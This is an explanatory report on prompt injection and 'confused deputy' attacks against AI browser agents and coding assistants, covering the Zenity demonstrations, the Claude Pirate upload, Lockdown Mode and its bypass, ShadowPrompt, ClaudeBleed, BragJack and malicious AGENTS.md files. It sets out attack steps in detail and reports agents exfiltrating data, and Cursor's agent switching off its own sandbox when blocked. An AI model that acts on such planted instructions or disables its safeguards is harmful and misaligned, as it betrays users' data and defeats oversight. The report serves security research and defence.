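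The attacks on private data began with an invitation or an email. Zenity put instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, the agent went to 1Password, revealed a stored username and password, and sent them to the attacker. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a user asking for a summary of recent emails, one of which made Claude run code that copied the contents of the Gmail inbox to Zenity's server. In another attack, Claude shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker's account, which would keep its access even if the user changed their Google password.

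A hijacked Atlas could also send messages in the user's name. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes a comment planted under a post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post, the comment diverted the agent to a malicious site. The agent then opened WhatsApp, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact. Such messages are more persuasive than the usual phishing email because they come from the account of someone the recipient knows. SC Media, which covered the Black Hat talk, reports that the researchers also made Claude send phishing emails.

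The same kind of comment led Atlas to Amazon, where it filled a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas's code stopped it from clicking the final purchase button, and Zenity's researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past this limit without success. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus treated the request as the customer's and placed it, so blocking the button did not prevent the purchase.

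Some of the demonstrated attacks damaged or altered things instead of stealing them. According to SC Media, the researchers got Gemini to delete servers a user rented from Amazon Web Services, and Atlas to make private GitHub repositories public. A malicious website could also fill the browsing history in all five products with pages the user never chose to visit. An assistant asked to summarise that history might then wrongly report that the user was interested in pornography or an embarrassing illness.

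Account takeovers have the longest-lasting effects. In the second 1Password attack, Comet changed the account password to one the attacker chose and sent out the email address and Secret Key. A second login factor would have stopped the attacker from signing in with them, but would not have protected passwords the agent read while the vault was open. Zenity used Claude to take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai by requesting login or reset emails and reading the codes in the user's Gmail. The Claude.ai account also gave access to old conversations, uploaded files and any connectors the user had set up. An attacker who started with one email could therefore gain access to the user's files that no longer depended on the browser.

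### Fixes and disputes

| Product | Reported to the maker | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1Password attacks | 3 November 2025 | Perplexity and 1Password added protections by 13 February 2026, some of them optional |
| Claude in Chrome | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme |
| Atlas | 11 January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February but issued no patch, and withdrew Atlas on 9 August |
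| Gemini in Chrome | Date not given | Google patched every flaw that Zenity reported |

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August 2026 that the Claude and Atlas findings remained unpatched. Bug-reporting platforms label a report "informative" when it is useful but does not call for an immediate fix. SC Media did not give a separate response from Microsoft, saying only that the companies other than Google had been unable to reproduce some flaws, had seen others before, or did not consider them worth fixing.

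Zenity announced in March that Perplexity had fixed the underlying problem in Comet before the disclosure, but Zenity's technical account is more guarded. According to that account, Perplexity had improved its injection detection and made the agent ask for confirmation more often, but users had to list any sites the agent should never enter themselves. 1Password had added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. Zenity says the two settings together would have prevented the attack, but neither was on by default. The Decoder also reported that the default configuration remained exposed. 1Password maintained that its product had no vulnerability, since the agent was using a session the user had opened.

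Zenity says some makers treated the behaviour as intended. In *PleaseFix*, its co-founder Michael Bargury (2026) calls the powers behind the attacks "design choices, not vulnerabilities", though he considers them bad choices. An agent that reads one site and acts on another is doing what its maker advertises, so there may be no single faulty line of code to correct. The maker can still keep the agent out of a password manager, and Google's patches suggest that some attacks were fixable. Zenity has a commercial interest in the issue, and it announced $125 million in new investment during the week of the conference. Its detailed accounts of the Comet, Claude and Atlas attacks make those findings easier to assess than the ones known mainly from press reports of the talk.

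### Harm to actual users

Researchers produced all of these harms in tests, and none of their reports identifies a member of the public who lost data or money this way. The security vendor PointGuard AI notes in its summary, *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

Later accounts can easily misreport demonstrations as attacks with real victims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes Zenity's findings as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the event it describes is Zenity's Black Hat conference presentation, so the entry is not evidence of actual harm. Zenity did report a real criminal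 campaign that week, but it did not involve a hijacked browser. The campaign spread through skills, which are add-on instructions for agents, and targeted programmers' login credentials.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that an attack hasn't happened when victims would be unlikely to notice it. In Zenity's Claude demonstration, the user received the email summary they had asked for while their inbox was being copied. In the Comet demonstration, the agent returned to the calendar and reported success. A real victim of either attack would have had little reason to suspect the assistant, and the websites would have received requests from the user's own browser. Victims would be much more likely to notice a phishing message to every WhatsApp contact, a deleted server or an unexpected charge from Amazon, though they might still blame a stolen password.

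## How does private data leave through network access?

In most of Zenity's demonstrations, the stolen data left through the user's own browser. An assistant without a browser can also leak data when it runs code in a sandbox, loads an image from the web or fetches a page. Each of these actions may send a request to an outside computer, and that request can contain data the assistant has read.

An assistant can leak private data just by opening a web address, because the server receives any text that follows the domain name. If hidden instructions get an assistant to add the user's booking number to an attacker's address and open it, the attacker can find the number in the server's records, even if the page doesn't exist. OpenAI responded to such attacks by having ChatGPT open addresses only exactly as it received them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT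 User Steal Data*, a researcher then got around this rule with an attack called ZombieAgent. The attacker prepares fixed addresses in advance, and the assistant leaks the data one character at a time by opening the address that matches each character.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination that makes these thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside. Anyone who can get an agent with all three to read their text can use the agent to steal private data.

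One of his examples is an assistant that handles email. An attacker sends the user an email asking the assistant to forward the user's password reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. A mailbox meets all three conditions by itself because it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send mail out.

Removing any one of the three stops the theft, as with the stages of an attack that Trail of Bits describes. If the user gives the assistant a separate mailbox that receives only newsletters, the assistant may still follow the instructions in the attacker's email, but it has no reset messages to forward. If the assistant can read only messages that the user wrote, the attacker's email never reaches the model. If the assistant can read the whole inbox but cannot send mail, open web addresses or load images, the reset messages stay in the inbox.

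An assistant that can't send anything might still delete the messages or give the user a false summary. Willison's three conditions cover only theft, while Anthropic's two for Cowork, untrusted material and the power to act harmfully, also cover damage.

People usually want an assistant because it can work with private data and outside content, so makers tend to work on the third condition, the ability to send data out. Willison notes that companies promptly fixed the flaws behind almost all the data thefts he had collected, usually by closing the route the data had taken. Closing every route is difficult because there are so many. A tool can leak data through a request to another service or through an image, and even an assistant with no network access can write a link that contains the data and sends it out when the user clicks on it.

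People can also assemble the combination by accident. MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and a maker can't check every mixture. GitHub's MCP server met all three conditions in a single tool. It could read public reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project.

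Willison has little faith in products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways, and only one has to get past the detector.

### An upload through Anthropic's own address

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a theft from Claude's code sandbox that used only an approved route. The sandbox's default network setting at the time, "Package managers only", let Claude's code contact a short list of domains, mostly for installing software. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he read through that list and noticed the first entry, api.anthropic.com.

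Programs use this address to reach Anthropic's services, and every customer's programs use the same one. Anthropic tells customers apart by their API keys, secret codes that a program sends with its requests. One of the services, the Files API, stores an uploaded file in whichever account the key belongs to. Rehberger's attack made use of this:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a document, and the user asks Claude to summarise it.
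2. Claude follows the instructions and looks up the user's most recent conversation, using a feature that lets it search earlier chats. It saves the text to a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic. The program contains the attacker's API key in place of the user's.
4. The file appears in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can open it.

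The documented limit was 30 megabytes for one upload, and the program could upload several files. ZombieAgent's single characters look slow by comparison.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first try. Claude then refused the instructions for a long time and treated the visible API key as suspicious. Disguising the key didn't help reliably, but surrounding the harmful code with harmless code did. Rehberger gives no success rate, so his test shows that the attack was possible but gives little indication of how often it would have worked.

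The allowlist had worked as designed, because the upload went to an approved domain. But a domain name identifies the company that runs a server, and many customers have accounts on the same server, including some who steal data. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. An upload with anyone else's key would then fail, even to an approved domain. He also thought it quite possible that other domains on the list allowed similar attacks. GitHub, for example, lets strangers open accounts and store files.

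In its documentation, Anthropic warned about such leaks and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. To follow that advice, someone who wanted a document summarized would have to notice an upload among the steps of a running program. Users could also turn off network access or choose the allowed domains themselves. Rehberger worried that people would assume the default was safe because its name mentioned only package managers.

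Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger objected that safety deals with accidents and security with adversaries, and that the flaw was in the default network setting. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope and said a mistake in its process had led it to close this one.

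A company that treats the problem as one of model safety will train Claude to refuse such instructions, as Claude often did in Rehberger's tests, while a company that treats it as a security flaw will change what the sandbox can send.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

Someone outside Anthropic later reported the same route in Cowork, which Anthropic describes in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). A malicious file in the user's folder held hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The software that checked outgoing traffic allowed the upload because it was going to api.anthropic.com.

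Anthropic writes that it now thinks of the allowlist as a "capability grant", whereas it had previously thought of it as a filter for destinations. Approving a domain allows everything a program can do there, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

The fix resembles the one Rehberger had proposed. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on the user's real computer. Anthropic gives each virtual machine a session token, a temporary code that identifies it. A proxy (a program that traffic must pass through) now sits inside the virtual machine and forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry this token. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's uploads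 from those of any other customer's program.

Anthropic describes this repair for Cowork but doesn't say whether the web version's sandbox, which Rehberger attacked, has the same check. The token works only for a service that Anthropic runs itself. Anthropic would need a different restriction for a site such as GitHub, perhaps one that allows downloads and blocks uploads.

The rest of the article explains how Anthropic limits the damage from an agent that has gone wrong for any reason. Its three products do this differently:

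- On the Claude website, code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It has no access to the user's computer, and its files last only for the session.
- Claude Code runs on the programmer's own machine. The operating system lets its commands write only inside the project folder and denies them the network by default.
- In Cowork, the virtual machine contains only the folders that the user has chosen. Login credentials stay outside it.

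Anthropic chose the stronger isolation for Cowork because an office worker is less likely than a programmer to understand a command well enough to approve it. It has since loosened that isolation by moving two parts of the system out of the virtual machine. It moved the part of the agent that plans and talks to the user because Cowork had become unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved MCP servers installed on the user's computer, so the virtual machine does not restrict them, and users have to trust them as they would any other program they install.

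Two further failures involved Claude Code, which asks programmers whether they trust a folder when they open it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran code before the programmer had answered. In the simplest case, a programmer downloads a stranger's project to review it, and its settings file contains a command that runs when Claude Code starts. Claude Code read the settings before asking about trust. Anthropic has since changed it to wait for the answer.

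The other failure came from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an Anthropic employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's Amazon Web Services credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. All the runs used one well-made prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks work in general.

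The result shows a limit of training a model to prioritize the user's instructions. Here the user supplied the attacker's instructions, much as Comet users did by clicking a CometJacking link, so Claude had no third-party text to distrust. Anthropic says that only controls in Claude's environment could have stopped the theft, either a network rule that blocks the outgoing request or a file rule that keeps Claude from accessing the credentials.

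Cowork's virtual machine is strongly isolated, so companies' security software can't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic offers these companies activity logs to collect afterwards, but the logs may be of little help in detecting theft, since a theft through a permitted service appears as a successful, authorised request.

Anthropic says that the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable and that the parts that failed were ones it wrote itself, including the proxy that enforced the allowlist. It is hard for outsiders to verify that the widely used software has been dependable, though Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's article is still more informative than most. Willison (2026), who praised it, complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, so people can't judge how far to trust them.

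### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI offers users a more drastic way to keep private data from leaving, an optional setting called Lockdown Mode that disables or restricts many of the features through which ChatGPT connects to external systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February 2026 for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, where an administrator assigns it to users. On 4 June, OpenAI began to extend it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) lists the Free plan among those included.

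The restrictions below come from the December 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. The last column follows from how each feature works.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Route this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Requests to an attacker's server |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web | Image addresses that contain data |
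| Agent mode and deep research | Off | Pages opened during a long task |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The user cannot approve network access | Requests from that code |
| File downloads for analysis | Off | Download addresses that contain data |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections | Queries and messages to other services |

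In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses copies of pages that OpenAI already holds, and no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. Suppose ChatGPT again encounters a hidden instruction to open an attacker's address with the user's booking number at the end. The attacker's server receives nothing, because ChatGPT looks for the page only among the stored copies. These copies can be outdated or missing, so someone comparing hotels in Lisbon might see last month's prices or find no copy of a hotel's page.

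The same idea applied to connected accounts in June 2026. Help Net Security reported that personal users could keep connectors that work from data already copied to OpenAI, but not those that query the other service live. In workplaces with an administrator, the administrator decides which apps remain available. OpenAI advises against allowing ChatGPT to write to places where the audience is broad or uncertain. An attacker who can read a shared channel can get private data from a message posted there as easily as from a web request.

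Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can also turn it off for a single chat. Because memory stays on, that chat may draw on what the user said in chats where Lockdown Mode was on.

The mode does nothing to stop prompt injection. An attacker's instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. OpenAI also gives no guarantee against data theft. It says risk remains from apps the user has enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and techniques that attackers have yet to discover.

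Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it limits the third part of his trifecta, the ability to send data out, with fixed rules instead of an AI model's judgement. David C recommends the same approach for agents. Willison also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against someone determined to steal data.

OpenAI's own announcement says that some network features carry risks the industry has not yet fully addressed, and the company has begun to label those features. In February it described Lockdown Mode as suited to a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and unnecessary for most people. Skilled attackers may well focus on that group, but the description is less convincing as a guide to who could lose private data, because a hidden instruction in a public web page can affect anyone whose assistant reads it.

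### The bypass

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a route that Lockdown Mode did not cover. It uses ChatGPT's ability to write a web page and display a working preview of it inside the conversation. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that OpenAI introduced these previews in February 2026, the month it announced Lockdown Mode, and that the published list of restricted features did not include them.

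A preview runs code that an attacker may have influenced, so OpenAI put the code in a sandbox of two nested frames and kept it away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data. ChatGPT also asked the user before letting the code contact an outside site or open a new window.

OpenAI's check on new windows covered only the obvious way of opening one. The sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-up windows and let them run outside the sandbox. Check Point's researchers added another frame to the preview and opened a window from there, where the check did not apply. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share.

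In a web browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview, because browsers normally block pop-ups that the user didn't ask for. ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, didn't block them, so a person who chatted with the malicious GPT there sent their messages to the attacker's server without clicking on anything or seeing any sign of it. Check Point also used the window to display a fake ChatGPT update, but the victim had to click on a link to download the malware.

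OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the press reported it in November. Clubic's French article *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* says that OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions responsible and that the attack no longer worked when Check Point repeated it. OpenAI plans to close ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027.

The preview also had a separate flaw. About a week before the Check Point reports, the firm Parameter Labs described an attack that began with a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation. If the recipient opened the link and clicked once on the preview, the attacker's code ran as part of ChatGPT's website, inside the recipient's signed-in session, and could take over the account.

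Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a route to the public internet from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files through this route, which used the domain name system (DNS). Programs use DNS to look up a website's numerical address before connecting to it. A lookup for an invented name under the attacker's domain reaches a server the attacker runs, and the invented part can contain stolen data. A sandbox can therefore block every connection to outside websites and still leak data through DNS. OpenAI closed this route on 20 February 2026, according to TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era*.

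Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concludes that security controls for AI are only as strong as the application around them. Check Point sells security products, but the flaws support his conclusion. A fixed rule covers only the routes for data to leave that its designers thought of, and a new feature can open another route in the same month.

Flaws like these are easier to repair than prompt injection. OpenAI could remove two permissions, and Check Point could rerun the attack to confirm that it failed. When a company retrains a model to resist an injection, the failure of the old attack is much weaker evidence of a fix, because an attacker can reword the injection.

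## Can other software use the permissions a user gave the assistant?

Browser extensions, scripts on web pages and files on a computer can also give an assistant commands. Most of them have far fewer permissions than the assistant. But if the assistant acts on a command without checking who sent it, the sender can use the assistant's permissions too.

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its rights for someone else in this way. A hotel receptionist with a master key can make the same mistake. Suppose a stranger phones the desk, claims to be the guest in room 214 and asks the receptionist to let a friend in. If the receptionist doesn't check who is calling, the friend can get into the room without a key, even though the lock works and the receptionist is allowed to open the door.

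David C of the NCSC used the term for language models that follow instructions hidden in someone else's text. In ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and BragJack, three attacks that researchers published in 2026, ordinary software made the mistake before the model received the command. It accepted the command from the wrong sender and passed it to the assistant as legitimate. As with CometJacking, training the model to distrust web pages does little to help.

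### Why assistants make attractive deputies

A browser extension, a script on a web page or a text file could reach the user's signed-in accounts through an assistant with browser control. Without the assistant, an extension with access to one website can't open a mailbox on another, a script can't read other sites' data, and a text file can't do anything. Zenity Labs describes the threat as shifting from unauthorised code to unauthorised influence over a trusted agent.

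Browsers guard against unauthorised code with site isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes. Lee, Keum and colleagues point out in *Site Isolation is Dead* that an agent's tasks often cross this barrier.

Assistants also need a way to receive commands from outside. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) distinguishes an assistant's "brain", the model on the maker's website, from its "body", the privileged part of the browser that reads pages and clicks. The two exchange messages, and the body has to check which senders to accept messages from. Users may not know that such a channel exists. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* claims that Claude Desktop registered one in the Brave browser for an extension the author had never installed.

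### ShadowPrompt: any address ending in claude.ai

A Chrome extension can list the web addresses it accepts messages from. Claude's extension accepted messages from every subdomain of claude.ai. One type of message, meant for demonstrations to new users, contained a prompt that the extension passed directly to Claude.

Not all the code on those subdomains was Anthropic's. The company Arkose Labs supplied Anthropic's CAPTCHA and hosted parts of it on a claude.ai subdomain. Koi Security, which sells software for checking browser extensions, found an old version of one part still online. It had a cross-site scripting flaw that the current version lacked. The attack, which Koi named ShadowPrompt, used it like this:

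1. A user who has Claude's extension visits the attacker's page. The page loads the old CAPTCHA component in an invisible frame.
2. The page sends the component some text to display, with code hidden in it. The component doesn't check where the text came from, and the code runs.
3. The code is now running at a claude.ai address, so the extension accepts a prompt from it.
4. Claude receives the prompt as a request from the user.

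The victim only had to visit the page. According to Koi, an attacker could then steal an access token for the victim's Gmail, read files in Google Drive, export chats with the assistant or send emails in the victim's name. The extension had more than three million users.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from claude.ai itself, and Koi verified that the attack no longer worked. People with older versions of the extension remained vulnerable until Arkose fixed its component on 19 February. The Hacker News (2026) reported the attack in March, after both fixes.

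### ClaudeBleed: any script on claude.ai

Anthropic's repair left the message channel in place for scripts on claude.ai. Those scripts can come from other browser extensions as well as from Anthropic. Ad blockers and translation tools, for example, work by adding their own scripts to a website's pages.

On 27 April 2026, LayerX reported that another extension could use this to control Claude. The victim had to have both Claude's extension and the malicious one installed, but didn't have to click on anything during the attack. The malicious extension ran a script on claude.ai that sent Claude's extension the same type of message Koi had used. Claude's extension checked the address, which was correct, and accepted the prompt.

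Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email. LayerX bypassed this with a script that repeatedly sent "Yes, proceed", which worked because Claude's extension didn't tie an approval to a particular action or check that it came from the user. Some actions remained blocked, including sharing a company's Google Drive files with outsiders. LayerX then changed the text on the page so that the "Share" button read "Request feedback", and told Claude to click it. Claude relied on the button's label and shared the file.

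In its tests, LayerX also copied code from a private GitHub repository and sent an email as the user. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’* quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who considers the altered page the most sophisticated part of the attack. He argues that watching an agent's prompts is not enough when an attacker can make a harmful action look legitimate to the agent.

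Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that it already knew about the problem and that the next version of the extension would remove the message handler. The new version, released on 6 May, kept the handler and added approval requests in Claude's side panel. These requests hindered the attack because an ordinary extension can't click on anything in another extension's side panel. But the old attack still worked in the Claude extension's "Act without asking" mode, which didn't show these requests.

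Users who had kept the default, "Ask before acting", were also exposed. LayerX found that a malicious extension could open a separate side panel that behaved much as if the user had chosen the other mode. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, the researchers got around the patch in less than three hours. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

Anthropic could have closed the route ClaudeBleed used by removing the handler, as it had said it would. AI Central is therefore too pessimistic about this case when it argues that approval requests can't restore the isolation that makers removed when they put agents inside signed-in browsers. LayerX also recommends that the extension accept messages only from named extensions, or only with an authentication token. But a token would be hard to keep safe on claude.ai, because a malicious script on the page might read or use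 it. The more basic difficulty is that a web address identifies a site but not the program acting there.

### BragJack: one extension, five assistants

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a technique that let a malicious extension take control of Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The extension needed permission to change web pages and network requests. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* compares these permissions to those of an ad blocker. Once the victim installed the extension, the attack required no further clicks.

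Each browser let a trusted web page send commands to its assistant, and the extension inserted its own code into that page. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), a Russian account of the research, explains how this worked in several products. In Chrome, the page was the Gemini web app that the browser displays in its own panel. The extension interfered with the app's traffic and inserted code, and Chrome then carried out the code's commands as if they came from Gemini.

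Comet accepted commands from several of Perplexity's domains, including a test domain that was less well protected than the main site. The test domain normally redirected visitors to the main site, but the extension blocked the redirect and took over the page. In the demonstration, Comet opened the test account's mailbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address.

Edge had separate modes for thinking and taking actions, which should have limited what a forced prompt could do, but Weizman inserted his prompt as the assistant switched between them. Ankura reports that the attack on Claude used a trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel. Anthropic had therefore trusted the wrong sender in three separately reported attacks, although the details differed.

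Clubic and Хакер give the following results and payments:

| Product | What the extension gained | Payment to Weizman |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Local files, page contents, screenshots and potentially the camera and microphone | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, browsing history and screenshots | $7,000 |
| Copilot in Edge | Control of the agent | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Emails and other data the agent displayed | $900 |
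| Claude in Chrome | Emails and other data the agent displayed | $600 |

Google fixed its flaw in January 2026 with Chrome 143.0.7499.192, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in early July with version 150.0.4078.48. Weizman knew of no real attacks that used the technique.

Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection. An injected instruction is hidden in content the model is reading for another purpose, so the model may not follow it. A forced prompt arrives through the channel the assistant uses for its real instructions. The model may still refuse the request itself, as Claude sometimes did in LayerX's tests, but there is no suspicious web page to indicate that the request is an attack.

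### Files that give orders

Forever Security also found an attack that needed only a text file. Coding agents look in a project folder for a file of standing instructions, named AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), a malicious AGENTS.md turned up on a Forever customer's computer. It looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines but was designed to make a coding agent install a harmful software package. Forever's software stopped the attack, but nobody knew how the file had got there.

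A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Operating systems ask the user before running a downloaded program, but this check doesn't cover text files. If someone then opens a coding agent in that folder, the agent may follow instructions in the file. Codex does so only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads if the user has worked there before.

In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders ran the command too. The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. In about half the attempts, Claude Code changed a setting so that its requests, including the user's login token, went to a server the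 researchers controlled. They used a captured token to take over the account.

Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts for either agent, so these rates are only a rough guide. But the original file was on a customer's machine before Forever studied it, so someone outside a laboratory had already tried to use a coding agent as a deputy.

### Browsers inside desktop tools

Several coding tools now have a built-in browser where the agent can preview websites or read documentation. On 29 October 2026 Forever published flaws in five of them: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Microsoft's code editor VS Code and Claude Desktop. A normal browser treats every page as potentially hostile, but the makers of these tools had relaxed some of those protections in their built-in browsers so that their assistants could work with local projects.

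Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that a web page could get Cursor's agent to run a program on the user's computer after the user pressed Enter once to approve a command. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. The attack did not always work. The article also reports that in Copilot, a page could display a false web address above a fake login form, which might trick the user into entering a password.

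In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a file in a malicious project could read other files on the computer and send them out. The victim had to open the project and click a link the assistant displayed. An attacker could collect login credentials for cloud services and other developer accounts this way.

| Tool | State of the flaw on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever had reported it |
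| Claude Desktop | No longer among the open flaws |
| Codex | Not fixed, and OpenAI had not answered Forever's report of 27 July |
| VS Code | Not fixed, and Microsoft had declined the report |

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their tools ask users whether they trust a project folder. Weizman says everyone accepts that prompt. Anthropic did accept a report that the security company Noma filed on 24 July, a day after Forever's. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes Noma's attack, in which the preview leaked credentials when a user asked Claude to review or edit a file from a public project. Noma got around Anthropic's first patch, and Anthropic then released a fuller fix in version 1.30096.1.

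Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever sells monitoring software for AI agents, so its report is also advertising, but he finds its technical evidence easy to follow. Given these reports, users of Codex and VS Code also face an awkward choice, because a project may look harmless and the dangerous link comes from their own assistant.

### Is a user with a malicious extension already lost?

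ClaudeBleed and BragJack work only if the victim already has a malicious extension. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* notes that BragJack therefore can't compromise just anyone remotely. One could argue that a user with such an extension is already compromised. An extension that can change every web page can read emails when the user opens them and record passwords as the user types, so it has little need of an assistant.

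The objection partly applies to BragJack. An extension with an ad blocker's access to all websites may be able to read the mailbox without Comet's help, so the agent mainly saves the attacker some work. But permission to change web pages does not normally include the camera, the microphone or files on the disk. In Chrome and Comet, the extension gained powers the user had not given it.

ClaudeBleed is a stronger counterexample. LayerX says its extension had no permissions. This is a slight exaggeration, because the extension declared a script that ran on claude.ai, so it could change that site. Even so, the extension turned access to one site into access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub accounts, which Chrome's permission system exists to prevent. The objection doesn't apply to ShadowPrompt, which needed no malicious extension.

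An extension that requests few permissions is also easier to distribute. LayerX thinks an extension like its own would probably pass a store's review, though it didn't report testing this. Harmful extensions with broader functions do reach the public. The security company G DATA (2026) found that an extension called Smart Sidebar collected information from AI chats. The extension had more than 400,000 users and an average rating of 4.6 stars. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes a campaign of fake AI assistants that targeted 260,000 Chrome users. These extensions spied on people directly, but their reach shows that the requirement that a user first install a malicious extension is not very hard to meet.

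Another reason to doubt the objection is that all five makers paid Weizman for his reports, even though each attack began with an installed extension. The Chrome flaw also received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. An extension that could see only one unimportant website may give access to the user's mailbox once the user adds an assistant, so it makes sense to review old extensions before granting browser control.

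## How often do attacks succeed?

In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of Claude's browser extension and published the results of its own attacks on it. The attacks covered 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios. They succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. Anthropic has replaced the models several times since, so these figures are now mainly a historical baseline.

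An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It is not the chance that a user will come to harm, because every attempt in the test starts with a malicious page, and most pages an agent reads are not malicious. The rate also depends heavily on the test setup.

### One model, two rates

Later in 2025, Anthropic tested browser use again with an attacker program that adapted to Claude's responses and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%, so the improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model.

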